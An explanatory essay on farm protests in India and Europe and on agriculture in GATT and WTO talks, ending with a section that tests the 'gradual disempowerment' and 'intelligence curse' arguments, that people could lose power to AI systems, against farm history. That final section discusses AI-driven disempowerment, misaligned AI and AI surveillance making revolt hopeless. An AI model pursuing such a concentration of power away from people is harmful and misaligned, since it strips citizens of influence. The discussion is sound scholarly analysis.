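### India's three farm laws

Indian states regulate their own farm trade. In many of them farmers sell grain in licensed wholesale markets called mandis, where buyers pay fees to the state and commission to agents. The federal government announces minimum support prices for more than twenty crops, though it buys mainly wheat and rice. In September 2020 Narendra Modi's government got three laws through Parliament:

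- One let traders buy outside the mandis, where states could no longer charge them fees.
- Another set rules for contracts in which a buyer and a farmer agree a price before sowing. It sent disputes to local officials and kept them out of the civil courts.
- The last let the government limit traders' stocks of grain, pulses, cooking oil, onions and potatoes only in emergencies, such as a steep price rise.

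None of the laws changed the minimum price, but farmers feared the laws would lead to its end. In Punjab, mandi fees and commission added about 8.5 percent to the price of wheat. If the minimum price was 2,000 rupees for 100 kilograms, a buyer in the mandi paid 2,170. A trader outside the mandi could offer the farmer 2,100 and still save 70, so farmers would gain at first. But the mandis might then lose their trade and close, the government might stop buying, and farmers would have to bargain with a few large companies.

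Farmers in Punjab and neighbouring Haryana had the most to lose, because state agencies bought most of the wheat and rice they sold. A government committee estimated in 2015 that only about 6 percent of farmers across India sold to the state at the minimum price. Punjab and Haryana also had larger farms, more tractors and long-established unions, and were a few hours' drive from Delhi. The commission agents, who also lend to farmers, backed the protest to save their own business, and Sikh temples helped feed the protesters.

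Punjab's farmers blocked railways that autumn and set off for Delhi on 26 November 2020. Police used water cannon and tear gas against them, and the farmers camped on the highways at the edge of the city. In January 2021 the Supreme Court suspended the laws, and the unions refused a government offer to keep them suspended for eighteen months. On 26 January some protesters left the route of a tractor parade and broke into the Red Fort, which reduced sympathy for the movement. That October a convoy that included a junior minister's car ran into protesters in Uttar Pradesh, and eight people died there and in the violence that followed. Modi announced the repeal on 19 November 2021. Parliament passed it ten days later, less than three months before elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh.

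The farmers also wanted a law guaranteeing the minimum price, but did not get one. In a letter, the government promised only a committee on how to make sure farmers receive the price, although Savage Minds (2026), a site that openly takes the farmers' side, reports that the government agreed to such a law in writing on 9 December 2021. On 26 November 2026, six years after the first march, farmers demonstrated for the guarantee again, and security personnel stopped them on their way to Delhi's main protest site, according to ETV Bharat's *Farmers' Mark Agitation Anniversary, Protest 'Proposed' India-US Free Trade Agreement* (2026). They want a price equal to the full cost of production plus 50 percent.

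Farm families are a huge part of India's electorate, so its case does little to explain why small groups of farmers keep influence in rich countries. Indian policy also holds farm prices down on balance, as the OECD's negative support figures show, and the protest did not change that. Five months after the camps closed, the government banned most wheat exports, which kept wheat cheap at home. The protesters had saved a system of government buying that mainly serves a few states. A committee appointed by the Supreme Court later reported that most of the farm organisations it consulted had supported the laws, although the unions leading the protest had refused to meet it.

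### What European farmers asked for and got

European farmers protested over different things in the winter of 2023–24. In Germany it was fuel tax, in the Netherlands and Flanders limits on nitrogen pollution, in Poland and Bulgaria grain from Ukraine, and in Spain and Greece drought and limits on water use. Finger, Fabry and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer Protests in Europe 2023–2024*, suggest that the protests were contagious, because farmers saw their neighbours on the news and saw governments respond quickly. These are the main demands and their results, including two later disputes:

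| Dispute | Farmers' demand | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, fuel and vehicle tax | Keep both tax breaks | Vehicle tax exemption survived; diesel refund shrank for two years, then returned in full |
| EU environmental rules | Fewer and looser rules | Pesticide proposal withdrawn; several conditions for payments loosened |
| UK inheritance tax | No tax on inherited farms | Tax in force, with relief for larger farms than first planned |
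| EU–Mercosur trade agreement | No agreement | In provisional use, with import quotas and extra money for farmers |

Germany is the clearest case of a retreat. On 13 December 2023 the government, short of money after a court ruling on its budget, announced that it would end a partial refund of tax on farm diesel and the exemption of farm vehicles from vehicle tax. *Farmers' Voices in European Protests* (Läpple, Thoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cuts would have saved €925 million and cost farmers an average of €26.50 a hectare. That is about €1,700 a year for a farm of average German size, 65 hectares. Farmers began protesting on 18 December. On 4 January the government kept the vehicle exemption, worth €485 million, and spread the end of the refund over three years.

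Farmers had saved more than half of the money in 22 days. They then held much larger protests, but the cut in the refund still became law in March 2024. The next government, under Friedrich Merz, reversed it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bauernverbände* (2026). Schunk's *Agrardiesel und Milchpreise* (2026) reports that a farm cooperative in Thuringia that got only €10,000 back in 2025 expects about €40,000 for 2026. Its manager did not see this as extra support, because farmers were only getting back what the state had taken.

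The link between protests and concessions is weaker in Brussels. In 2022 the Commission proposed halving the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030. Its president, von der Leyen, moved to withdraw the proposal in February 2024, during the farmers' protests, but the European Parliament had already voted it down on 22 November 2023, before most of the protests began. The protests may still have ended any chance of a second attempt.

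The protests had a more direct effect on the conditions for farm payments. To qualify, larger arable farms had to leave 4 percent of their arable land unproductive. The Commission proposed relaxing this rule in early 2024, which PBS's *As Europe's farmers find common cause in grievances* called a "sudden and symbolic concession". In May, a regulation abolished the rule and offered payments to farmers who leave land unproductive by choice. It also loosened rules on crop rotation and soil cover.

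Matthews (2025) notes in *The farmer protests in the EU* that governments had changed in several member states and that the largest group in the European Parliament had moved against green farm laws. Some of the concessions to farmers would probably have come without the protests, though perhaps more slowly.

In October 2024, Britain's Labour government announced that from April 2026 an owner's estate would pay 20 percent inheritance tax on farm property above £1 million, which had previously been exempt. Tens of thousands of people protested in London that November, and tractors returned to the capital several times. In December 2025, after some Labour members from rural seats declined to vote for the change, the government raised the threshold to £2.5 million. Leaving aside the allowances open to every estate, this cut the tax on a £3 million farm with a single owner from £400,000 to £100,000.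 Farmers hoped the October 2026 budget would scrap the tax, but the chancellor, John Healey, kept it, according to FarmingUK's *Farm inheritance tax stays as budget offers relief on fuel* (2026).

### The agreement with Mercosur

Farmers have had the least success against the European Union's trade agreement with the Mercosur countries (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay). They fear cheaper South American beef, poultry and sugar from farms that can use chemicals and drugs banned in the EU. France, Poland, Hungary, Ireland and Austria opposed the agreement, while Germany and Spain firmly backed it, according to El Día's *Polonia no pudo frenar el acuerdo Mercosur-UE* (2026). In December 2025 thousands of farmers protested in Brussels during a summit, and Italy asked for more time. The agreement was signed four weeks late, on 17 January 2026, after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen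 offered governments early use of €45 billion for farming and rural areas.

The EU-Mercosur agreement limits how much beef and poultry can enter the EU at a low tariff. The beef quota is 99,000 tonnes a year, about 1.5 percent of EU production. The EU can also take protective measures if prices fall by more than 5 percent, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo UE-Mercosur, seis meses después* (2026). On 21 January the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement is lawful.

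The trade part of the agreement took effect provisionally on 1 May despite the vote. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to suspend it, arguing that it would cut farmers' incomes. The court's vice-president dismissed the application because Poland had not shown a risk of serious and irreparable damage (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application*, 2026). The court has yet to give its opinion on whether the agreement is lawful. EU officials expect it in autumn 2027, according to Europa Press' *La CE prevé un "voto muy luchado" sobre el acuerdo UE-Mercosur* (2026), though MercoPress says it could take until early 2028. Parliament will vote on ratification only after the court gives its opinion.

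The same officials said in October that no price had fallen by more than 5 percent. Farmers did get one import barrier in September, when the Commission suspended imports of Brazilian meat, eggs and honey because of antibiotics that EU rules don't allow, but the Union could have taken this food safety measure without any protest. So far the farmers have won money and safeguards, and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

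### Who chose the concessions

Läpple and colleagues asked 2,232 farmers in Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to say in their own words why farmers were protesting. They compared the answers with 108 measures that the four countries introduced or announced up to September 2024. In Germany the measures matched the answers fairly well: 53 percent of farmers mentioned bureaucracy, and 12 of the 29 measures dealt with it. In the Netherlands only 17 percent mentioned rules on the environment or animal welfare, but 5 of the 14 measures dealt with those rules. In France 7 percent mentioned them, yet the government paused its plan to reduce pesticide use.

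The researchers' explanation is that Copa-Cogeca, the European farm lobby, had pressed hard for looser environmental rules, and that ministers tend to reach for solutions they already have. It probably also helped that loosening a rule doesn't use any of this year's budget. This evidence suggests that protesters created the pressure for concessions, but established lobbies chose many of them. However, the counts give a change in a form the same weight as a tax break, and the farmers in the sample had larger farms than average.

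Farmers with larger farms were also more likely to protest. In Germany, 82 percent of farmers in the top quarter by farm size had taken part, compared with 49 percent in the bottom quarter. The gap was similar in France and Belgium, but not in the Netherlands. Olson would have expected this, since a diesel refund is worth more to a farm that burns more diesel.

### Why tractors work

Distance makes farmers hard to organise, but tractors partly solve the problem. They can travel to a city by road, police find them difficult to move, and a few dozen can close a motorway. Farmers also have more time in winter. The German protests faded in March, when spring work begins.

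Farmers can also disrupt the food supply. Within a few weeks in 2024, they obstructed the port of Antwerp, German motorways and Rungis, the wholesale market that supplies Paris. *Farmers' protests*, from the German foundation Robert Bosch Stiftung, argues that empty shelves worry both supermarkets and politicians. Shops hold only a few days' supply of fresh food, so a blockade can empty shelves quickly. French farmers took down the roadblocks around Paris after the government promised more than €400 million.

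Farmers lose public support when they block roads. A Dutch survey of 7,738 people in early 2024 found that 39 percent supported the farmers' protests and 29 percent supported climate protests, according to NL Times' *Only 39% of Dutch support farmer protests, just 29% back climate activists* (2024). Support for closing roads was lower, at 19 percent for farmers and 11 percent for climate activists, according to DutchNews.nl's *More support for farmers until they block the roads* (2024).

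People may agree more with farmers' demands, or they may judge the same action differently depending on who does it. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands by De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, the same protest action received more public support when the movement criticised environmental policy than when it favoured it. A minister who orders police to clear a road may therefore lose more public support when farmers are blocking it. But most of the Dutch public opposed road closures by either group, so sympathy limits what a government can do to farmers more than it obliges the government to pay them.

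Elections pushed European politicians to respond quickly. Matthews's *Farmer Protests and the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) describes national governments and EU authorities hastily assembling responses a few months before the June vote. Elections can't be the whole explanation, because the British government made concessions more than three years before it had to hold one.

Farmers are too few to decide most elections, but other rural voters may follow them. The Farmer–Citizen Movement (BBB), which grew out of the Dutch nitrogen protests, won about 19 percent of the vote in the 2023 provincial elections, although only about 2 percent of Dutch workers farm. Established parties elsewhere could see how fast they might lose rural voters. In France, radical-right leader Marine Le Pen openly supported farmers' blockades, according to the European Center for Populism Studies' *How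 European Populists Turn Farmers’ Anger into Political Power*.

The number of votes the protests moved is much harder to estimate. Politicians may have made concessions because they feared losing rural voters, even if few would have switched. The BBB joined the government in 2024, but a court ruled in January 2025 that the state must still meet its legal nitrogen target for 2030. The party won only 4 of 150 seats in the October 2025 election.

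### Blocking a change and winning a benefit

In February 2024 farmers from Punjab set off for Delhi again, this time mainly to demand a legal guarantee of the minimum price. Police stopped them at the Haryana border, where they camped for 13 months, about as long as the first protest had lasted. The farmers refused the government's offer to buy pulses, maize and cotton at the minimum price for five years. Punjab's police cleared the camps in March 2025. A Punjab union that began an open-ended protest in August 2026 was still asking for the guarantee, according to Hindustan Times.

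Other things had changed since 2021, as the second protest had fewer unions behind it and never reached Delhi. But its demand was also harder to grant. Repealing the laws restored the old rules and cost the budget nothing, while a guarantee for every crop would have committed the state to large purchases, or forced private buyers to pay more, for as long as the law lasted.

In the late 1970s, the American Agriculture Movement demanded that the government guarantee "parity" prices, and in February 1979 its members drove thousands of tractors to Washington and blocked traffic. Congress had raised some support prices the year before, but it never granted parity. French farmers won new money in 2024, but only as one-off aid. Their government promised only to argue for guaranteed minimum prices.

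Procedure favors protests against a change, because a government can drop its plan without needing a majority for anything new. It can also retreat partway, as Germany and Britain did. Protesters who want a new benefit have to persuade ministers, legislators and whoever controls the budget. European farmers succeeded most against measures that were new or not yet in force. The diesel cut was three weeks old when the German government retreated, and the 4 percent rule dated only from 2023. Farmers had less success against the trade agreement with Mercosur, which had been under negotiation since 1999 and had the support of large export industries.

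Finger and colleagues conclude that such protests are an effective way for farmers to assert their influence. They based this on a wave of protests in which governments conceded a great deal, and researchers rarely study small or unsuccessful protests. On 4 June 2024, five days before the European elections, the Dutch group Farmers Defence Force demonstrated in Brussels with similar groups from seven other countries. Far fewer people came than expected, and Copa-Cogeca kept its distance, according to The Conversation's *Europe's far right wants to be the farmers' choice*. There is no record that the demonstration won anything, although the protesters again brought tractors and raised most of the same grievances as in February.

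A fair test of whether protests make governments retreat would list all farm protests, including forgotten ones, and record what each demanded and got. Finger and colleagues used such a list, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project, but only to map how the protests spread. Until somebody also records demands and outcomes, the main evidence is the order of events. That evidence is strong for the German vehicle tax, because the government reversed its own decision within weeks, but weak for the pesticide law, because Parliament had already rejected it.

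## Agriculture in world trade negotiations

Farmers' opposition delayed the Mercosur agreement by a few weeks at most, but disputes over farming have held up worldwide trade talks for years. The round that governments opened in Doha in 2001 has never finished.

World trade negotiations began under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947. Its members cut tariffs in a series of negotiating rounds. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over GATT's rules in 1995 and now has more than 160 members.

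### Farming under GATT

GATT covered all goods but made exceptions for farm products, so the claim by many writers that it excluded farming isn't strictly true, as Swinbank (2022) explains in *The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture*. It banned import quotas, but a government could keep one on a farm product if it also limited production at home. It also allowed export subsidies for farm products, as long as the exporter didn't take more than an "equitable share" of world trade. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, describes a dispute over European wheat flour in which the panel could not decide whether Europe had taken more than its equitable share.

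The United States had helped to write these exceptions, but they were too narrow for its own farm law. Section 22 of that law provided for limits on imports that undercut the government's price supports, even if American farmers were not cutting production. In 1951 Congress ruled that no trade agreement could interfere with farm programmes. In March 1955 the other GATT members waived American obligations on tariffs and quotas wherever these conflicted with Section 22. They considered a time limit but decided against it, according to GATT (1988). By 1988 the United States was using the waiver for only four groups of products but still defended it. According to Raghavan's *U.S. Sugar Regime for GATT Panel* (1988), it blocked a European request for a panel on the waiver.

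Other governments had little reason to accept strict farm rules while the largest economy was exempt from them. Negotiators left farm policy aside in the first seven rounds (Anderson 2009, *Political Economy of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives*). By 1998, tariffs averaged 5 to 10 percent on industrial goods and more than 40 percent on farm goods.

Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate, from a model of the world economy, that farm and food policies caused 70 percent of the welfare cost of all goods-trade distortions in 2004. Farming was a small part of trade, but its higher tariffs help explain its large share of the cost. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose farm goods are 6 percent of trade and face a tariff of 40 percent, while other goods are 94 percent and face 7.5 percent. Waste grows with about the square of the tariff, so multiplying each share of trade by the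 squared tariff gives 9,600 for farm goods and about 5,300 for the rest. Farming therefore causes 64 percent of the waste. The real share is probably higher, because the barriers themselves keep farm trade small.

### The Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round opened in 1986, when farm surpluses were near their height. The United States insisted on a farm agreement, as did the Cairns Group of 14 exporting countries, which included Australia, Argentina and Brazil. The round was a "single undertaking", so a government that wanted the new rules on services or lower industrial tariffs had to accept the farm part too.

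Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations. The United States wanted to cut most farm support by 75 percent and export subsidies by 90 percent. The European Community offered 30 percent, counted from 1986, so it had already made part of the cut. The Latin American members walked out and the meeting broke up. A year later Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, combined all parts of the negotiation in a single draft. The MacSharry reform of 1992, which replaced some price support with payments per hectare, then gave European negotiators something to offer.

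That November, American and European negotiators settled their differences at Blair House in Washington, while the United States was threatening prohibitive duties on European wine in a separate dispute over oilseeds. The deal reduced the planned cut in the volume of subsidised exports from 24 to 21 percent and exempted the new hectare payments and their American equivalents from any cut. France still objected, and won a higher starting point for the export cuts before the round ended in December 1993, three years late.

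The resulting Agreement on Agriculture has three parts, or "pillars":

| Pillar | Rich countries, 1995–2000 | Developing countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Turn quotas and levies into tariffs; cut tariffs by 36% on average and at least 15% each | 24% on average, at least 10% each |
| Domestic support | Cut trade-distorting support by 20% | 13% |
| Export subsidies | Cut spending by 36% and volume by 21% | 24% and 14% |

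The agreement also ended the American waiver, so for the first time the largest farm exporter accepted the same rules as everyone else. But governments measured most cuts from 1986–88, when world prices were low and support was high, so the countries that had subsidised most got the largest allowances. Critics still resent this.

The tariff rule was easy to satisfy because the 36 percent cut it required was an average. A country with a 200 percent tariff on butter and a 4 percent tariff on coffee could comply by cutting the butter tariff by 15 percent, to 170 percent, and the coffee tariff by 57 percent.

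### Moving payments between boxes

The agreement sorts domestic support into "boxes" according to how much it distorts trade:

- The amber box holds support tied to prices or output, such as guaranteed prices. Only this box has a ceiling, and small amounts (up to 5 percent of a product's value in rich countries) don't count towards it.
- The blue box holds payments under schemes that limit production, for example payments on a fixed area of land.
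- The green box holds support with little or no effect on trade, including research and decoupled payments.

Suppose a country grows 20 million tonnes of grain and guarantees farmers 150 a tonne. The WTO measures this support against a fixed reference price from 1986–88, which here is 100, the same as the world price. The country's amber support is then (150 − 100) × 20 million, or 1,000 million, and the ceiling on that support falls to 800 million.

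| Policy | Guaranteed price | Amber support | Other payments | Total for farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 1,000 million | None | 1,000 million |
| Lower price, hectare payments with planting limits | 120 | 400 million | 600 million (blue) | 1,000 million |
| No guarantee, decoupled payments | None | 0 | 1,000 million (green) | 1,000 million |

Both changes bring the country well under its limit, and farmers lose nothing. Foreign exporters gain something, since farmers who aren't paid by the tonne have less reason to overproduce. But a government can also reduce its amber support in ways that make no difference to foreign exporters. If it abolishes the guaranteed price but keeps a high tariff, the home price stays near 150 and the counted support falls to zero. Japan did much the same with rice in the late 1990s, and its amber total fell by about three quarters.

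### Did the rules change farm policy?

Swinnen, Olper and Vandemoortele (2012), in *Impact of the WTO on Agricultural and Food Policies*, compared farm support in 28 countries before and after WTO rules applied to each one, using data from 1986 to 2009 and allowing for income, farm trade and the previous year's policy. The rules had no statistically significant effect on total support as a share of production, but they lowered the share of support that came through prices by about 4 to 6 percentage points.

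That effect is larger than it looks because it builds up over time, as each year's policy depends partly on the previous year's. In OECD countries, the estimates imply an eventual drop of 17 to 19 percentage points. The share actually fell by 33 points, from 82 percent in 1986–88 to 49 percent in 2007–09, so the rules could account for about half of the decline. In the European Union, direct payments rose from 3 to 60 percent of support over the whole period.

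The estimated effects of the rules on total support in OECD countries are negative and, built up in the same way, would amount to a fall of 9 or 10 points in support as a share of production. They are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they don't show that the rules had no effect either. The effect is also hard to isolate because most rich countries came under the rules in the same year, 1995, and the tests don't adjust for world prices, which rose sharply in 1995–96 and would have shrunk price support anyway. The safest conclusion is that the rules helped change how governments pay farmers, but it is still uncertain whether they changed how much governments pay.

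### The Doha Round

Governments promised that the Doha Round would help poor countries, many of which export farm goods. At Cancún in September 2003, Brazil, India, China and other developing countries formed a bloc to demand deeper cuts in rich countries' farm support, and four West African countries asked for an end to cotton subsidies. The meeting formally broke down over proposed rules on investment and similar subjects, which many poor countries refused to discuss while they were getting so little on farming.

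The talks came closest to success in Geneva in July 2008. The United States offered to cap its trade-distorting support at $14.5 billion a year, about twice what it was then spending, so American farmers would have lost nothing at first. The talks collapsed over a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs above their agreed ceilings when imports surged. The compromise text set the trigger at imports 40 percent above their recent average, and India wanted about 10 percent. India and China, which had hundreds of millions of small farmers, rejected the 40 percent trigger, and the United States refused to lower it.

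The 2008 collapse is therefore poor evidence that small farm sectors in rich countries are powerful. Farmers were a huge group in the countries that wanted the stronger safeguard, and the rich countries' offers had hardly threatened their own farmers.

India buys grain at a guaranteed price to feed its poor. The WTO still measures this support against a 1986–88 reference price, so inflation makes it look much larger than it is. If the reference price is 100 a tonne and both the Indian and the world price have risen to 400, India appears to give farmers 300 a tonne, although it pays them no more than the world price. At Bali in December 2013, members agreed not to bring cases against existing stockholding programmes of this kind while they looked for a permanent solution, due by 2017. In July 2014 India blocked a separate agreement to simplify customs procedures, which mainly helps traders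 in other goods. It held out until the other members confirmed that the promise not to bring cases would last until they found a permanent solution, which they still have not done.

In Nairobi in December 2015, World Trade Organization members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies. Rich countries were to end them immediately for most products, and other countries were to follow later. These subsidies had cost the European Community about 10 billion ecu a year in the early 1990s, but it had stopped paying them by 2015, so the agreement mainly prevents their return.

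Joseph Glauber, an economist and former American farm negotiator, counts these decisions and one on food aid as the only substantive results since the farm talks began in 2000. The March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, added no others, and it closed without a declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Farming wasn't the main obstacle this time. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) traces the deadlock to a dispute over how long to extend a ban on tariffs on digital trade, with the United States wanting a much longer extension than Brazil.

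Some farm groups were content with the lack of a result on agriculture. USA Rice's *The WTO's MC14 Concludes Last Month with No Actionable Outcomes on Ag* (2026) quotes the group's president, Peter Bachmann, who had told Congress beforehand that there was no need for a result "just for the sake of an outcome", especially one that could harm agriculture.

### When exporters outweigh farmers

The WTO decides by consensus, so a government that fears its farmers can stop a deal that would benefit its manufacturers. Manufacturers may not fight hard enough to prevent this. Suppose a deal cuts the tariff on a machine maker's exports from 5 to 3 percent and its own country's tariff on grain from 50 to 30 percent. The machine maker's foreign customers would pay about 2 percent less. If the world price of grain is 100, a local farmer's price would fall from 150 to 130, about 13 percent, which could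 wipe out his profit.

Davis examined when governments have nevertheless opened their farm markets. She compared 267 cases in which the United States negotiated over a farm product with Japan or Europe between 1970 and 1999. She graded each by how firmly it tied farming to other sectors, from separate talks on beef up to the Uruguay Round. The figures show how much each kind of pressure raised the estimated chance of a major opening, in percentage points:

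| Pressure | Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm link between farm and industrial talks | 70 | 41 |
| GATT ruling against the policy | 66 | No clear effect |
| Strongest American threats | 38 | No clear effect |

Exporters have a reason to lobby for farm concessions when these are firmly linked to deals in other sectors. After Dunkel published his single draft agreement in 1991, Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, urged the government to be more flexible on farming, and Japan later agreed to import some rice. In the 1998 talks among Pacific countries, each government could choose which sectors to open. Japanese business stayed mostly silent, and Japan refused any concession on fish.

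These results probably exaggerate the effect of linkage. Davis counted turning a quota into a tariff as a major opening, however high the tariff, and the Uruguay Round, which scored highest for linkage, required this conversion. In *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book *Food Fights over Free Trade* (2003), Schoppa also objects that governments fight over how to structure the talks. Europe kept farming separate from industrial tariffs in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, but the United States and the Cairns Group prevented this in the Uruguay Round. Linkage may therefore partly reflect the exporters' existing strength.

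Linking agriculture to other issues also lets countries block agreement on those issues to protect farm interests, as India did in 2014. Linkage helped farm exporters in the Uruguay Round because the package included new rules on services and patents that large companies badly wanted. The Doha package offered those companies less, since industrial tariffs in rich countries were already low.

A WTO ruling may not end a farm subsidy if the government would rather pay than change its policy. Brazil won a WTO case against American cotton subsidies in 2005. In 2010, when Brazil was about to retaliate against American goods and patents, the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The agreement protected American exporters and let the United States keep most of its cotton subsidies until the next farm bill.

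Exporters can also seek lower tariffs outside the WTO. Bilateral and regional agreements usually open trade in most industrial goods while keeping quotas on the most sensitive farm products, as the EU-Mercosur agreement does with beef. A car maker that can get lower tariffs this way has little reason to push for a WTO deal on agriculture.

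## Does influence follow economic usefulness?

Farmers lost most of their economic importance but kept much of their political influence. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think most people could not do the same. According to their economic-dependence argument, governments treat citizens well because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation, and will stop if machines can replace people.

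### The argument step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI even if no AI system tries to seize it. Machines would outcompete people at paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship. The economy, culture and the state respond to people largely because people take part in them, so people would lose influence over all three, and losses in one would speed up losses in the others.

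Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI did the work, the money would come from AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to invest less in their people as they come to depend on AI companies for revenue the way oil states depend on oil.

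The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* stresses that even the most powerful ruler needs other people, who can in effect veto the political order by refusing to contribute to it.

Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including government and war.
2. Governments then get their revenue and security from AI instead of from people.
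3. Governments look after a group mainly because they need its work or taxes.
4. A group whose work nobody needs can't protect itself for long with votes, organisation or legal rights.
5. Most people therefore lose their influence over governments.

Farm history mainly tests premise 4 and, to some extent, premise 3. It has no bearing on premises 1 and 2, which are predictions about technology and public finance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit, argues that the most convincing versions of the argument also need either misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people didn't intend, or power concentrated in a few people's hands.

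Drago and Laine hold a mild version of premise 4. They accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but think incentives outweigh this inertia in the long run because states compete, and a state that spends heavily on unproductive people may fall behind its rivals.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this argument against the history of farm support, so the comparison here has not yet faced criticism. Jedlička (2026) comes closest, with a general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He criticises Kulveit's paper and a similar one for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He lists organised resistance and institutional lock-in among the things they leave out, and both helped farmers. But his main historical example is weapons, and he doesn't claim that AI will repeat any past case.

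### The case for farmers as a counterexample

When the United States began large-scale price support in 1933, about a fifth of its workers farmed. Fewer than 2 percent do now, yet Congress raised support prices again in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the Agriculture Department expected real farm income to rise by nearly 40 percent that year, with government payments providing about three quarters of the increase. So farmers depended on the government more than the government depended on them. This was already true decades ago, when Resources' *Politics and the Farmer* called American farming "peculiarly dependent upon government".

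South Korea is a harder case for the argument that influence follows economic usefulness. Its policies put farmers at a disadvantage in the 1960s, when most Koreans farmed, and favoured them most in the 1990s, after most farm workers had left the land. China and India also held farmers back when their economies relied most on farming. A government that needs a group's output has a reason to get it cheaply, so it may tax the group more heavily instead of treating it better.

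This is only partial evidence against premise 3, because farm prices are just one part of how a state treats people. South Korea paid its farmers badly, but it sent their children to school, and those children became its factory workers. Drago and Laine's argument is largely about schooling and similar investments, so this part of Korea's history supports it.

The way farmers won also counts against the idea that their power came from being able to withhold their produce. The National Farmers' Organization failed each time it tried to hold crops off the American market. Farmers did better with votes, lobbying, seats on legislative committees and tractor blockades on motorways, which stop traffic whether or not anyone needs the farmers' crops.

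### The reply

Farmers' influence may depend more on voters' belief that they need their own farmers than on whether they do. Fewer farmers were needed as farming shrank, but people needed as much food as before, so farmers arguably never stopped being useful. *The farm bill survived. Who supports it?*, a blog post in The Christian Science Monitor, attributes public sympathy for farmers partly to the fact that everyone would die without food. But Switzerland, Norway and Japan are among the countries that support their farmers most, even though they could replace much of their home-grown food with cheaper imports.

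Farmers were also cheap to support. Total support for farming in OECD countries costs about half a percent of GDP, too little to make any state fall behind its rivals. Paying each member of a group half the average income costs 1 percent of national income if the group is 2 percent of the population, and 30 percent if the group is 60 percent. Growth could make the larger bill affordable. If average income rose tenfold and the payment stayed the same, the cost would fall to 3 percent of national income. Drago and Laine accept that AI might make people comfortable in this way, but they doubt that comfort would last for people with no power to defend it.

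Office workers, factory workers and shopkeepers paid for farm support, and governments still needed all of them. Farmers used elections, courts and parliaments that served all working people. If AI replaced nearly everyone, no large group of economically useful people would be left to keep those institutions working for the rest. This seems to be the best reply to the farm case, because no country has supported its farmers under such conditions.

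Most farm families left for other work. Someone who sold their farm in 1960 and took a factory job no longer received farm subsidies or needed them. The farmers who kept their influence were those who stayed, often because they had more land.

People who worked on farms without owning land did much worse. The American cotton programme of 1933 paid landlords to plant less, and many of them then evicted their sharecroppers. The federal laws of 1935 and 1938 on unions, minimum wages and overtime left out hired farm workers, who still lack federal rights to unionise and to overtime pay. Sharecroppers lost out when landlords needed less of their labour, as the economic-dependence argument would predict. But most Black sharecroppers in the South couldn't vote, and that may be why they lost out. Hired workers had little influence even though many farms still depended on them, so within farming,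 influence went with land and votes more than with work.

Workers displaced by AI would still have votes, unlike most Black sharecroppers, but many would own little. People with large shareholdings in AI companies would be more like landowning farmers.

Another reply is that farmers' influence has been declining all along, but with a long delay. RANE's *Europe's Agriculture Sector Faces More Competition in the Future* (2018) reported that farming's share of the European Union's GDP had halved to about 1.4 percent in two decades, and that its share of jobs had fallen from 8 percent in the early 1990s to 4 percent. The consultancy concluded that farm lobbies had lost influence as a result. Support has fallen as a share of European farm receipts, and the next EU budget may cut it further. But the average payment per farm rose, and a few years after RANE's report governments gave way to farmers'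 protests.

Drago and Laine don't say how long institutions can resist incentives, so no delay, however long, could prove their theory wrong. American farm support has lasted more than ninety years. If people who lost their jobs to AI kept their influence that long, most would have it for the rest of their lives.

### Oil states as a second test

Drago and Laine rely mainly on oil-rich states, whose governments can fund themselves with oil money without taxing many people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Oman, as figures that Drago and Laine quote suggest. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil income per person, a little above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in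 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Both countries had autocratic rulers who didn't need their people's taxes, so the need for taxes can't explain the difference. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that such rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic, such as Norway, did not. This fits the farm evidence, because governments mostly helped farmers who could cause them political trouble.

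Drago and Laine object that rulers can take back concessions made under threat, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Farm history partly supports the objection about concessions, since New Zealand withdrew nearly all its farm subsidies. It can't test the objection about AI and drones, because every government that faced a tractor blockade had to rely on human police.

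### What one case can prove

Farmers are good evidence against the claim that a group must lose its influence soon after the economy stops needing it. They are much weaker evidence against Drago and Laine, who describe a tendency that societies can resist, because a single counterexample doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens.

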